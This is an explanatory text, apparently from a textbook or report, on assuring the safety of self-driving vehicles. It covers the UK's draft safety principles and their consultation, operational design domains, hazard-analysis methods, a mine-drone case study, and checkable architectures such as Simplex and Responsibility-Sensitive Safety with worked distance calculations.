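The present government issued a call for evidence between 10 June and 1 September 2025 and received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. In its summary of the responses, the Department for Transport records that some respondents thought the standard too low. They argued that it accepted the current number of deaths and that the public would expect more of a machine. Others said that a higher standard would delay the vehicles and therefore their safety benefits. A few doubted that the phrase had a fixed meaning, since the courts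 have never set an absolute standard for careless driving.

The Department for Transport also commissioned six workshops, two each in Leicester, Stirling and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers meeting separately. Its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports the results. The 84 participants questioned an expert, sorted driving scenarios and discussed what evidence would convince them. Most drivers thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent. None of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed, and they described frequent crashes and impatient motorists.

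Participants generally supported the "careful and competent driver" standard but found the words vague. "There are 15 different opinions about what it means," one driver in Stirling complained. Some participants had assumed that about half of all drivers would qualify. Participants accepted the standard more readily after the facilitators showed them a graph placing the careful and competent driver well above the average one. Their support was therefore partly for the researchers' explanation, which the phrase itself does not contain.

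### The ten draft principles

The government's draft, published on 17 June 2026, set the standard as equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers, although the Act allowed a higher one. The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard. It also argued that demanding more than the draft UN regulation on automated driving, which uses almost the same phrase, would delay the vehicles' arrival.

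Under the ten principles, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code;
2. keep control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
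8. interact safely with emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. suit the territory where it operates, with any comparison to human drivers using data from similar places and from sober, attentive, law-abiding drivers.

Most of these describe behaviour, as respondents and workshop participants did when they talked about good driving. An examiner can also assess behaviour before a vehicle goes into service. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner. This benchmark is much clearer, although it still describes a person.

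The tenth principle could have considerable effect, because a company that relied on American crash rates would have to show that American conditions were comparable to local ones. The department supports its case with Waymo's research, which reports 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that such results would carry over to London's complex roads.

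### Why the draft has no numerical target

A respondent and a workshop participant each suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department gave several reasons for declining. Serious crashes are so rare that the first British services will not drive far enough to show that a vehicle has met the target. Crash rates also differ between types of road, and some police forces' local records are unreliable. The main reason was that the minister must decide whether to authorise vehicles before they are on the road, and collision figures are only available afterwards.

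These are good reasons not to make a crash rate the test for authorisation, but they are much weaker reasons for having no numbers at all. The detection distance in the taxi example is a number that engineers can measure on a track before launch. The department's reasons also leave room for a crash target in later yearly reviews, once there is enough data.

The researchers who ran the workshops recommended adding a standardised set of concrete, measurable criteria to the benchmark. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supported the draft as a foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but called for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Industry respondents to the earlier call for evidence were warier of extra British measures and wanted the government to rely on the UN regulation. Some did not consider near misses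 a useful way to judge a vehicle.

### Why it leaves out explainability

The government considered principles on explainability (a usable account of the machine's choices), resistance to cyberattack and the ability to drive without human monitoring. It decided that the last was already implicit in the draft and that the other two were "best dealt with elsewhere". The consultation document says where to find the government's approach to cyber security, but gives no equivalent reference for explainability.

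Of the 61 respondents who answered a question about these exclusions, 61% agreed with the government's approach and 26% disagreed. The question covered all three exclusions together, so it is unclear how many respondents supported excluding explainability in particular. Supporters mostly thought that other parts of the approval system would handle the excluded subjects better. Their position is coherent, because the principles exist to test whether a vehicle drives safely, and a vehicle could drive safely even if no one could explain its choices.

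Opponents replied that the public will not trust vehicles whose behaviour it cannot understand, and that unfair treatment is harder to challenge without an explanation. Moreau and Mousavi (2024), in *Trustworthiness by design*, make a more practical case for specifying explainability from the start, with the same importance as other requirements. They argue that designers must settle who each explanation is for and what it should contain. If a taxi does not record what it detected at a crossing, nobody can reconstruct that afterwards. The workshop researchers also saw a growing need for developers to show how their systems interpret a scene and choose a response.

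Leaving explainability out of the principles is defensible if another binding rule covers it before the first vehicles are authorised. Until such a rule exists, the critics have the stronger argument.

The consultation closed on 9 September (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). The government does not appear to have published its response by 25 November, when MPs debated driverless vehicles. The Institute of the Motor Industry has objected that the draft contains no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles (Salisbury, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, 2026). Parliament must approve the final statement, and the government expects the wider rules to be in place in the second half of 2027.

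### Three kinds of openness

The British process let people comment on the requirements. A company or government can also be open by publishing its safety arguments and data, or by using open-source code and open standards.

| Kind of openness | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Participation in requirements | Whether the rules reflect people's concerns, and why the designers rejected a suggestion | Whether the machine follows the rules |
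| Published safety arguments and data | Whether the reasoning holds and the figures support it | Whether the company left anything out |
| Open-source code or open standards | How the written rules work, or what a test demands | How learned components behave, and what software the cars are really running |

In the zebra crossing case, a wheelchair user who took part in the process could ask for separate limits for each group, and a statistician could use published data to check whether the taxi meets them. A researcher could not have learned from the workshops' evidence how often any real car fails to detect a wheelchair.

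The reliability of published data depends on the company's record-keeping. The department cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for the overall driving population. Insurance claims are a useful check because injured people have a reason to file them whatever the company thinks, but the study used data that Waymo provided. Several respondents to the call for evidence wanted the government to require independent verification of companies' data.

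Open-source code gives outsiders only part of what they need to judge how a machine will behave. Anyone can download Autoware, an open-source driving system, and read the rules its programmers wrote, but they can't tell from the code how often a learned component overlooks a wheelchair. To find that out, they need either the trained model and a good set of test images, or the results of someone else's tests. An open standard can be more useful here than open code, because everyone can see what a test requires and different companies can run the same one.

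A company that wants outsiders to be able to catch its mistakes therefore needs at least the first two kinds. Participation produces good rules, but nobody can enforce them without data, and data collected without participation may be an accurate measure of the wrong thing.

### How openness fails

The British consultation had a mixed effect. Respondents and workshop participants shaped the list of behaviours, and the department published reasons for rejecting many of their suggestions. But the Act had fixed the minimum standard before the workshops began, and calls for a higher one had no effect. In 2025, some respondents asked for a principle on technicians' competence, and the motor institute was still asking for one in November 2026. Of those who answered, 85% supported the most popular idea, a principle on equality and fairness, but the government had already proposed it.

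A consultation can also leave out the question that people most want to discuss. *Rejecting acceptance*, a paper on public dialogue about self-driving vehicles, criticises a common model in which organisers expect greater awareness to lead to acceptance and then adoption. This model treats people as future users of a product rather than as citizens with a say in whether and how it arrives. The British workshops covered how people would judge an automated vehicle, a narrower question than what the vehicles should be for. The transport writer Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, complains that the national government has held no informed discussion of the vehicles' implications. His complaint is too harsh on the work on safety, but fairer on jobs and congestion. The London Assembly committee did examine those two subjects, and it wants the government to transfer the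 power to license driverless services to the city's transport authority.

The principles are too vague to test. One way to check this is to ask what observation would count as a breach. Two careful assessors could watch the same recording and disagree about whether it shows a breach of "behave in a predictable manner". The first principle is more precise than it looks because it brings in the Highway Code, under which drivers should leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph. Some vagueness is useful, since an exact rule such as the 25 km/h limit will not suit every street. The company should keep each broad principle and publish measurable criteria under it, which it can revise when they stop serving the principle.

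**Some of the people most affected do not take part.** None of the 65 organisations that answered the call for evidence was classed as a disability group or an academic body, while seven were vehicle developers or manufacturers and nine were insurers. Other respondents did raise the risk that vehicles might fail to recognise wheelchairs, guide dogs or small children. In Norfolk, only 11 non-drivers attended a meeting about transport, partly because the journey to the venue in Norwich put off others, including some of those with the worst transport.

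The workshop researchers state that their participants were not representative of the population, and they recommend testing the wording on a representative sample. That would not be enough for fairness, because a group that makes up 1% of the population would have, on average, fewer than one member in a representative sample of 84. Organisers should therefore recruit extra participants from the groups that face the greatest risk, go to where they live, and pay them for their time.

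Developers have a reasonable case for secrecy. Their vehicles work in different conditions, so a company that operates in crowded city centres may report more incidents than one that keeps to quiet suburbs, even if its vehicles drive better. Industry respondents warned that people would misread figures without this context, and argued that the data should be aggregated and anonymised before publication. Camera footage can also identify passengers and passers-by, a detailed list of detection failures could help someone attack the cars, and competitors could copy expensive test scenarios. A company that publishes alone may also look worse than rivals that record less.

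These arguments justify protecting particular items, but not withholding everything. Aggregation could also hide what the fairness requirement is meant to reveal, because an average doesn't show the result for wheelchair users. The seven companies that refused to tell a US senator how often their remote staff step in were withholding a rate that identifies no passenger and gives an attacker very little help.

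A workable compromise is to give an independent assessor all the data in confidence, including the raw recordings and the full list of failures, and to publish less. The public would get detection and incident rates for each group of road users, with the distance driven and the type of road, in a format that all companies must use. Each time a company withheld something from the public, it would have to give the assessor a specific reason and a date for reviewing that decision. The workshop participants would probably accept this, as they said they might not look at all the data themselves. They trusted independent certification and real-world results most, and had little trust in what manufacturers told them directly.

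## Finding the hazards and fixing the limits of operation

A taxi that detects pedestrians 40 metres away in drizzle may not do so in heavy rain, or when low sun shines into its cameras. The company therefore has to decide which conditions its requirements cover before it can look for hazards in them.

### Writing limits that someone can test

"Dry weather and rain" is too vague an entry for the taxi's operational design domain (ODD). It allows any amount of rain, and two testers could disagree about whether sleet counts. A testable entry gives a quantity, a limit and a way to measure it, such as "rain up to 10 mm an hour, averaged over one minute, measured at the car".

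ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, provides a hierarchy of conditions to choose from and a format for recording them. It includes no tests for those conditions or rules for monitoring them, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*. If engineers write the ODD in a strict enough format, software can check it. *VeriODD* (2025) describes translating an ODD from a structured text file into logic so that a solver can determine whether particular conditions fall inside the limits.

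UN regulators adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The draft emphasised defining the operational design domain (ODD), according to a law firm's briefing (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). However, the UN working group says the first version leaves out a common vocabulary for ODDs (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS IWG*). Two companies can therefore both exclude "heavy rain" from their ODDs but mean different amounts of rain.

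Deciding how much detail to include in an ODD is hard. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot whose ODD mentions walls but not their material. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can miss a translucent wall. But ten conditions with five possible values each produce nearly ten million combinations, so engineers should subdivide a condition only where the difference could affect safety.

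### Noticing the boundary in time

The taxi must also detect when it is about to leave its ODD. It may have no sensor for the quantity that a limit is set on, so engineers use a substitute. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that uses its rapid wiper setting as a sign of too much rain. This is acceptable because the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the limit.

The taxi also needs a safety margin below its rain limit. Suppose rain can intensify by 1 mm an hour every minute, the taxi may need two minutes to find a safe place to stop, and its sensor can read 1 mm an hour too low. To stay within a limit of 10 mm an hour, it must start looking for a place when the sensor reads 7. It should not set off again at 6.9, or rain close to the threshold would make it stop and start repeatedly. The designers might make it wait until the reading has stayed below 5 for ten minutes.

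A flash flood can put the taxi outside its ODD however large the margin, so the taxi also needs a fallback for when it is already outside. Engineers should test how it recognises the boundary as it approaches from inside, crosses, approaches from outside and re-enters. Each time, the taxi might react too early or too late, detect a boundary that isn't there, miss a real one, or keep its conclusion for too long.

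A taxi can also be within its written limits and still face something its learned components cannot handle. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that limits on a system's surroundings do not always match the limits of the data those components can handle. For example, low sun just after a shower can produce glare unlike anything in the training images, even though every weather reading is acceptable. The taxi therefore has to check its images as well as the weather.

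### Broken parts, weak designs and unsafe commands

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers consider the different ways each function, such as steering, could fail. They rate each hazard for severity (S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (E0 to E4), and how easily the people involved could avoid that harm (C0 to C3). Together the ratings give an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development.

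Suppose a steering fault pulls the car slowly towards oncoming traffic, and engineers rate it S3 and E4. If almost any driver could correct it, they rate it C1 and the fault requires level B. In a driverless taxi nobody on board can correct it, so the rating becomes C3 and the fault requires level D.

This analysis would not have prevented the Uber crash in Tempe, because no part had broken. The software followed its design, including the delay before braking. ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm. Engineers look for "triggering conditions" that expose a weakness in a system working as designed. A person wheeling a bicycle across a dark road is one example.

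The standard divides scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) explain in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that verification focuses on known hazardous scenarios, while validation searches for unknown ones. Once engineers know about a hazardous scenario, they can redesign the machine or exclude the scenario from the ODD.

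System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), from Nancy Leveson's group at MIT, looks for unsafe commands. Engineers draw a diagram of everyone and everything that controls something else, including the feedback each controller receives. For the taxi, it would show the remote assistant, the driving software and the brakes. For each command, the engineers consider what happens if it:

- never comes;
- comes in the wrong circumstances;
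- comes too early, too late or out of order;
- stops too soon or lasts too long.

They then work out what could lead to each unsafe command. In Austin, a remote agent wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals, so the answer was given in the wrong circumstances. During the San Francisco power cut, remote agents' answers came too late. The analysis can catch both problems because the diagram includes people outside the car.

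The results of STPA depend on how complete its diagram is. If the engineers leave out the city's emergency dispatchers, they are unlikely to think of a dispatcher waiting on hold. Hodge and colleagues add that the method can generate a great many scenarios, but only a small share of them are rare.

### SACE, stage by stage

SACE, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is a process for combining such analyses and building a safety case from the results. It has eight stages:

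1. Define the operating context. Engineers state what the machine will do by itself, its ODD, and the scenarios it will meet there, such as passing a parked van.
2. Find the hazardous scenarios. At each point where the machine makes a decision, engineers compare what is really there with what the machine believes is there. If a child is in the road and the taxi believes it is clear, keeping its speed is dangerous. If the road is clear and the taxi believes a child is there, a sudden stop could cause a collision from behind.
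3. Write a safe operating concept. This contains requirements for the behaviour of the whole machine, and tighter limits for when something fails. A shuttle that loses its long-range sensors might continue at low speed.
4. Divide the requirements among the parts. The 25 km/h rule becomes a detection distance for the vision software and a response time for the brakes, and engineers can trace both back to the rule.
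5. Choose a design that can meet the requirements, and justify it.
6. Look for failures that the design itself could introduce. Engineers apply guide words to each part. For vision software, "less" means detecting too few objects, and "other than" means mistaking one thing for another. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "erroneous but credible", for wrong information that looks right.
7. Deal with operation outside the ODD, including the boundary tests above.
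8. Verify the machine by testing, mathematical proof or both, and explain why the evidence is sufficient.

Engineers go back to earlier stages as they learn more. Hawkins and colleagues describe a shuttle whose cameras work badly in strong, low sun, which might cause it to drive too close to the footpath. The team would discover this at stage 6 and might then go back to the ODD defined at stage 1 and restrict the hours of service.

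SACE assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined, covers only the period before launch, and concentrates on one machine at a time. A taxi company, for example, would have to analyse separately what happens when hundreds of cars request help at once.

### The mine drone that must return alone

York's ASUMI project applied SACE to a drone that inspects underground mines and flies home by itself if it loses its signal. *ASUMI* (Hodge, Lewinska and colleagues) identifies three basic hazards of the return flight: the drone could damage something it hits, damage itself, or cause a fire or explosion. *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same kind of return flight in more detail.

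In their scenario, a pilot flies the drone into newly blasted side tunnels that are too dangerous for people to enter. The operational design domain (ODD) includes darkness, heat, dust, falling rock and uneven floors, with no satellite positioning. Flights last at most about 15 minutes. The main corridor has reflective markers on its roof, but the side tunnels have none.

This drone cannot safely land where it loses contact, whereas a taxi in trouble can usually stop. The drone's battery could catch fire and ignite methane or coal dust, and nobody could safely fetch it. The first design therefore records the pilot's commands and, if the drone loses contact, reverses them to fly it back along a route that was clear on the way in. However, the drone may drift off that route, and rocks may have fallen since.

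The table combines the hazards from both works with the causes and requirements from Ryan and colleagues. They planned to use simulation, staff training and a formal model of the control software as evidence, and the last column applies that plan to each cause.

| Hazard | Cause | Safety requirement | Planned evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying into a wall or fixed object | Dust in the rotors makes the drone drift | Use the roof markers and tunnel features to work out its position | Simulated flights with drift |
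| Flying into a wall or fixed object | Something new blocks the route | Staff add no objects during a flight, and the drone detects and avoids obstacles | Training records, simulated flights with new obstacles |
| Flying into a wall or fixed object | The software misses a recorded command | Timestamp the commands, check their order, and hover when uncertain | Checks on the software model, simulated flights with commands removed |
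| Fire or explosion after landing | The drone cannot calculate a route home | Go to the nearest marker and hover, then land only if contact does not return and flying time runs out | Checks on the software model, simulated loss of the route |

The last requirement still allows the drone to land in the mine, so some risk of an explosion remains. Somebody has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

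The simulation helped early on by revealing an error in the logic that stopped the drone from reversing its commands, but it was much weaker as evidence of safety. The simulated tunnel walls did not register collisions, so the simulation could not properly test the hazard that most concerned the team. Repeated runs gave different results, and the team did not observe the drone using markers, avoiding obstacles or coping with a lost route. Their physical test space did not reproduce the harsh conditions of a mine either. The later paper *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) presents a more systematic way to generate varied tests for a mine drone and detect safety violations as they happen.

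### Hazards that injure nobody

All the hazards in the table involve physical damage. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots first published in 2016, extends the same approach to psychological, social and environmental harm. For example, a friendly recorded voice might deceive a passenger into thinking that a person is monitoring the ride. Riders may come to rely on the taxi to check for cyclists and stop looking before they open the door. The ODD can also create unequal risk, because a taxi that ends its trip in heavy rain would inconvenience most riders but could strand someone who uses a wheelchair.

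An entry for loss of privacy might begin with the cabin camera, which the company installs because no driver is there to notice that a passenger is ill. The hazard is that stored recordings could reveal who visited a clinic and with whom, and the cause is that the taxi keeps video of every ride in case someone needs it. The requirement could be that the taxi deletes the video within an hour unless a passenger calls for help or the car crashes, and that staff must record a reason before they open any video that remains. As evidence, an independent auditor would check 1,000 randomly chosen rides for video that should have been deleted and try to open recordings without giving a reason.

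Under this requirement, a passenger who reports an assault the next day may find that the video has been deleted. Engineers cannot calculate how long to keep video as they would calculate a stopping distance, so the company should ask passengers, including those who feel least safe travelling alone.

### Using AI agents to find rare scenarios

The methods so far rely heavily on people to think of what could go wrong. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework*, Hodge and colleagues used two language models running on a laptop for part of this work. One wrote scenarios, and the other criticised them so that the first could improve them. A simulator then ran each scenario. If the scenario exposed a weakness, the system prompted for similar ones, and otherwise it prompted for something new.

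The researchers tested a simulated robot that had learned to visit numbered tiles in order, in a round room, without hitting obstacles. They compared 512 of the AI's scenarios with two random sets of the same size, running each scenario 50 times. The robot failed more often and had more collisions in the AI's scenarios. In one of the worst, with a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, it had 144 collisions over the 50 runs. The AI also described each scenario in words, which helped the researchers see that such clusters were a recurring problem.

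The random scenarios covered the possible layouts better than the AI's did. The AI generally used ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum allowed, and arranged the obstacles in patterns such as circles and lines. This makes the comparison less convincing, because a crowded room is harder to cross wherever the obstacles are. A random set that always had ten obstacles and 20 tiles would have shown how much the AI's choice of layout contributed. The obstacles also stayed still, whereas real hazards such as children and cyclists move. Hodge and colleagues recommend random generation for breadth and AI agents for difficult cases, which seems sensible on this evidence.

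### Why no list can be shown to be complete

Neither people nor AI agents can show that they have found every hazard. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), no one can list every conceivable driving situation. Distances, speeds and angles vary continuously, so even a scene with one child and one parked van has endless versions.

Engineers can group the variations into types, but they may leave out a feature that matters. A team could test every combination of weather, light and traffic in its ODD without considering a citywide power cut. Expert reviews and records from real journeys can reveal missing features, but they cannot prove that the team has found them all.

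A company can estimate how often it will meet a new type of event. Suppose it has logged 5,000 unusual events, and 20 of them are the only examples of their type. The chance that the next unusual event will be of an unseen type is roughly 20 in 5,000, or 0.4%. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. It assumes that future journeys will resemble past ones, so it may be badly wrong when the service expands to a new district. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the unseen events will be.

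## Choosing an architecture that can be checked

Since no team can list every hazard, the machine's design has to provide some protection against the ones nobody foresaw. A machine's architecture is its division into parts and the rules for which parts can overrule others. The architecture also determines what engineers can check, because they can prove far more about a short braking program than about a large neural network.

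### One learned system, separate modules, or both

In a modular driverless taxi, perception software finds objects in the sensor data, prediction software estimates where they will go, a planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. In an end-to-end design, one learned system turns the sensor data into a path or driving commands.

End-to-end driving dates from 1989. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes ALVINN, a vehicle whose small neural network turned a 30-by-32-pixel road image and some laser readings into a steering direction. Modern systems usually learn by imitating human drivers, and some then improve by trial and error.

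The best argument for modules is that engineers can trace a fault. If the taxi brakes for no reason, they can check whether the perception software reported an object that was not there or the planner braked too readily in response to a correct report. They can then repair the faulty module without changing the others. However, each module passes on only what its designers thought the next one would need. Kapse gives the example of perception software that outputs a label and a box around each object. The planner receives "pedestrian" and a position, but may not receive the information that the person is looking at a phone. Errors also pass from one module to the next, so a misread traffic light produces a bad plan.

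End-to-end training avoids the first problem because the data determine which details matter to the final decision. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that this approach is replacing modular design as the dominant strategy in engineering and business. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, instead sees growing interest in moving from single end-to-end systems to modular ones.

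In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo explains that it has replaced many small models with a few large ones but rejects a pure end-to-end system because its decisions are hard to understand. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that the pure end-to-end systems the company tried could not meet its safety requirements at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are relying on end-to-end driving. Waymo gave no figures for the systems it rejected, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo favours would also protect its lead.

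The evidence for end-to-end learning is stronger on performance than on safety. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most published work offers better benchmark results but no formal guarantees. Some newer systems also accept instructions in ordinary language, which adds a hazard. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that reverses because a passenger tells it to, without properly checking what is behind it. A car that accepts instructions has to recognise and refuse dangerous ones while still obeying reasonable ones.

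Engineers can also train a system end to end and still give it outputs that people can read. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that passes learned numerical codes between its parts but also produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which other software can check. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews research systems that also produce a readable version of their internal data on a separate branch. This output helps only if it matches what the planner used, and engineers have to test that separately.

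### The case for a hybrid

In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) argue for dividing the work between learned components and written rules. A learned component could read the speed-limit sign, and a rule could keep the car below the limit. Rules may be enough for staying in lane on a clean, well-marked motorway, while a road covered in sand probably calls for learning. The designers must also choose how to build the component that determines whether the road is clean or sandy.

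They argue mainly that an engineer can implement a requirement such as "brake when a stationary obstacle is within stopping distance" in several ways and test the result, but that it is much less clear how to write a requirement for a network that learned to avoid collisions from examples. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, add that written models alone cannot cope with the complexity of the real world, so they want a hybrid that trades some performance for trustworthiness. Both papers argue from engineering principles and do not compare finished machines.

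A checked part can also be added to a learned driver. The guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) checks each driving command against explicit traffic-safety rules and replaces any unsafe command with the closest safe one. The driver does not have to be retrained, and task success rose by 15%. The guard needs access to some of what the driver has detected, so it would not work with a completely sealed system.

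A hybrid looks like the best choice for the taxi. The learned driver handles the varied situations on the street, and a small program enforces the few limits that matter most, such as 25 km/h when passing a parked van.

### Decisions whose reasons people can read

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses actions by explicit reasoning. Its "beliefs" are stored statements about the world, its "desires" are goals, and its "intentions" are the plans it has committed to. Suppose a lorry blocks the taxi's lane. The agent would:

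1. update its beliefs to include "lane blocked" and "oncoming lane not clear";
2. check its goals, which are to reach the destination and to avoid collisions;
3. look through its plans, each of which has a trigger and a condition, and find that "overtake" requires a clear oncoming lane but "wait and ask for assistance" does not;
4. commit to waiting, carry out the next step, and start again with fresh beliefs.

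The log would show the belief, goal and plan behind the choice, so an investigator could read why the taxi waited. Engineers can also analyse an agent's possible choices mathematically before release. The weak point is the source of the beliefs, which Farrell and colleagues note is often left implicit. If the perception software misses a cyclist, the agent could choose a dangerous manoeuvre, and the log would show valid reasoning from incomplete beliefs.

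The monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop, or MAPE-K, suits a different job, which is adapting the machine when conditions change. The K stands for the knowledge that all four steps share. Suppose dirt on a sensor cuts the distance at which the taxi detects pedestrians from 40 metres to 25:

1. **Monitor:** the software records the shorter distance.
2. **Analyse:** it compares this with the 36 metres the taxi needs to brake gently from 40 km/h, and finds a shortfall.
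3. **Plan:** it selects a limit of 30 km/h, from which gentle braking takes about 22 metres.
4. **Execute:** it applies the new limit and books the taxi in for cleaning.

Designers can combine the two. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater inspection robot in which a BDI agent handles analysis and planning inside such a loop. The loop can also sit above the agent and change its goals, for example when a drone's battery runs low. In their nuclear inspection example, a BDI agent could act as the independent safety system, blocking unsafe commands and giving its reasons.

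### The Simplex pattern

Simplex is the best-known architecture in which a simple part limits a complex one. It has an untrusted controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify, and a trusted controller, which does less but is simple enough to check thoroughly. A monitor selects which one controls the machine. *S3A* (2012) describes this as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists uses in pacemakers, aircraft electronics and remote-controlled cars.

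Both controllers receive the sensor data and each computes a command. The monitor works out where the untrusted controller's command would take the machine. If the trusted controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the machine carries out that command. If not, the trusted controller takes over.

The monitor therefore has to act before the machine breaks a safety limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "admissible" if it breaks no safety limit, and "recoverable" if the trusted controller can keep the machine within the limits from then on. A taxi doing 40 km/h ten metres from a stationary lorry is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the taxi needs about 16 metres to stop. If the monitor waited until then to hand over, the trusted controller could not prevent a crash.

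The monitor also needs a margin for the time between its checks. If it checks every tenth of a second, the taxi could travel 1.1 metres before the next check. The untrusted controller might also be accelerating the taxi at 2 metres per second squared, which would add half a metre to the stopping distance. The monitor should therefore switch when the lorry is about 17.4 metres away.

Switching back needs a margin too, or control could switch rapidly between the controllers. The monitor might return control only when the taxi has several metres to spare, much as the taxi in the rain waits until the weather is clearly better.

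Proving in advance which states are recoverable is difficult, so engineers often settle for a smaller region they can prove is safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that checks based on such regions run quickly but can become too cautious. The taxi would then brake in situations it could have handled.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) present a method that checks commands at runtime, so designers do not have to verify the backup controller in advance. They proved the architecture safe and showed that it prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The method needs more computing during operation, and the machine must store a safe plan in case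 a check does not finish in time.

Another way to reduce unnecessary braking is to let the learned planner revise its plan before the safety layer overrides it. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the safety layer sends the planner the positions of verified obstacles so that it can do this. The end-to-end driver in the study could not accept such constraints, so the researchers had to test the idea on a separate planner. A company that wants this option has to choose a driver that can accept these constraints.

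### Working out a safe following distance

A monitor needs a precise rule for when to intervene. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, set out several in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They tried to express the legal duty to take reasonable care in mathematics, starting from five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not assume right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

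The first rule gives a minimum following distance. It assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it plausibly can. The car behind accelerates until it responds, then brakes at a rate it can be sure of achieving. Two cars travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) might have these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | Minimum safe gap between the cars | To be calculated |
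| *v* | Speed of the rear car | 15 m/s |
| *u* | Speed of the front car | 15 m/s |
| *t* | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Greatest acceleration of the rear car before it responds | 2 m/s² |
| *b* | Braking the rear car is sure to achieve | 4 m/s² |
| *f* | Hardest braking expected from the front car | 8 m/s² |

The formula is:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*f*)

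If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, which is 7.5 + 0.25 metres. By then it is travelling at 16 m/s and needs another 256 / 8 = 32 metres to stop. The front car travels 225 / 16 = 14.06 metres while it brakes, which reduces the gap the rear car needs. The minimum gap is therefore 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 metres.

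The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is short. The cars cannot touch unless the gap first shrinks to *d*, and at that moment the rear car still has just enough room to respond, brake and stop, even in the worst case the formula allows. If it always brakes to a stop at that point and does not set off again until the gap is safe, it never hits the car in front. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes safe again.

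RSS fits naturally into a Simplex design, with *d* as the switching point and firm braking as the trusted response. It does not matter how the untrusted controller works. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS more as a way to break safety down into conditions that people can check than as a method of driving. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction or towards each other.

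### How the answer depends on the assumptions

Changing one value at a time shows how much the safe distance depends on judgement:

| Change | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 38.1 m |
| The rear car is sure of only 3 m/s² | 36.4 m |
| The rear car is sure of 6 m/s² | 15.0 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 28.5 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 39.8 m |

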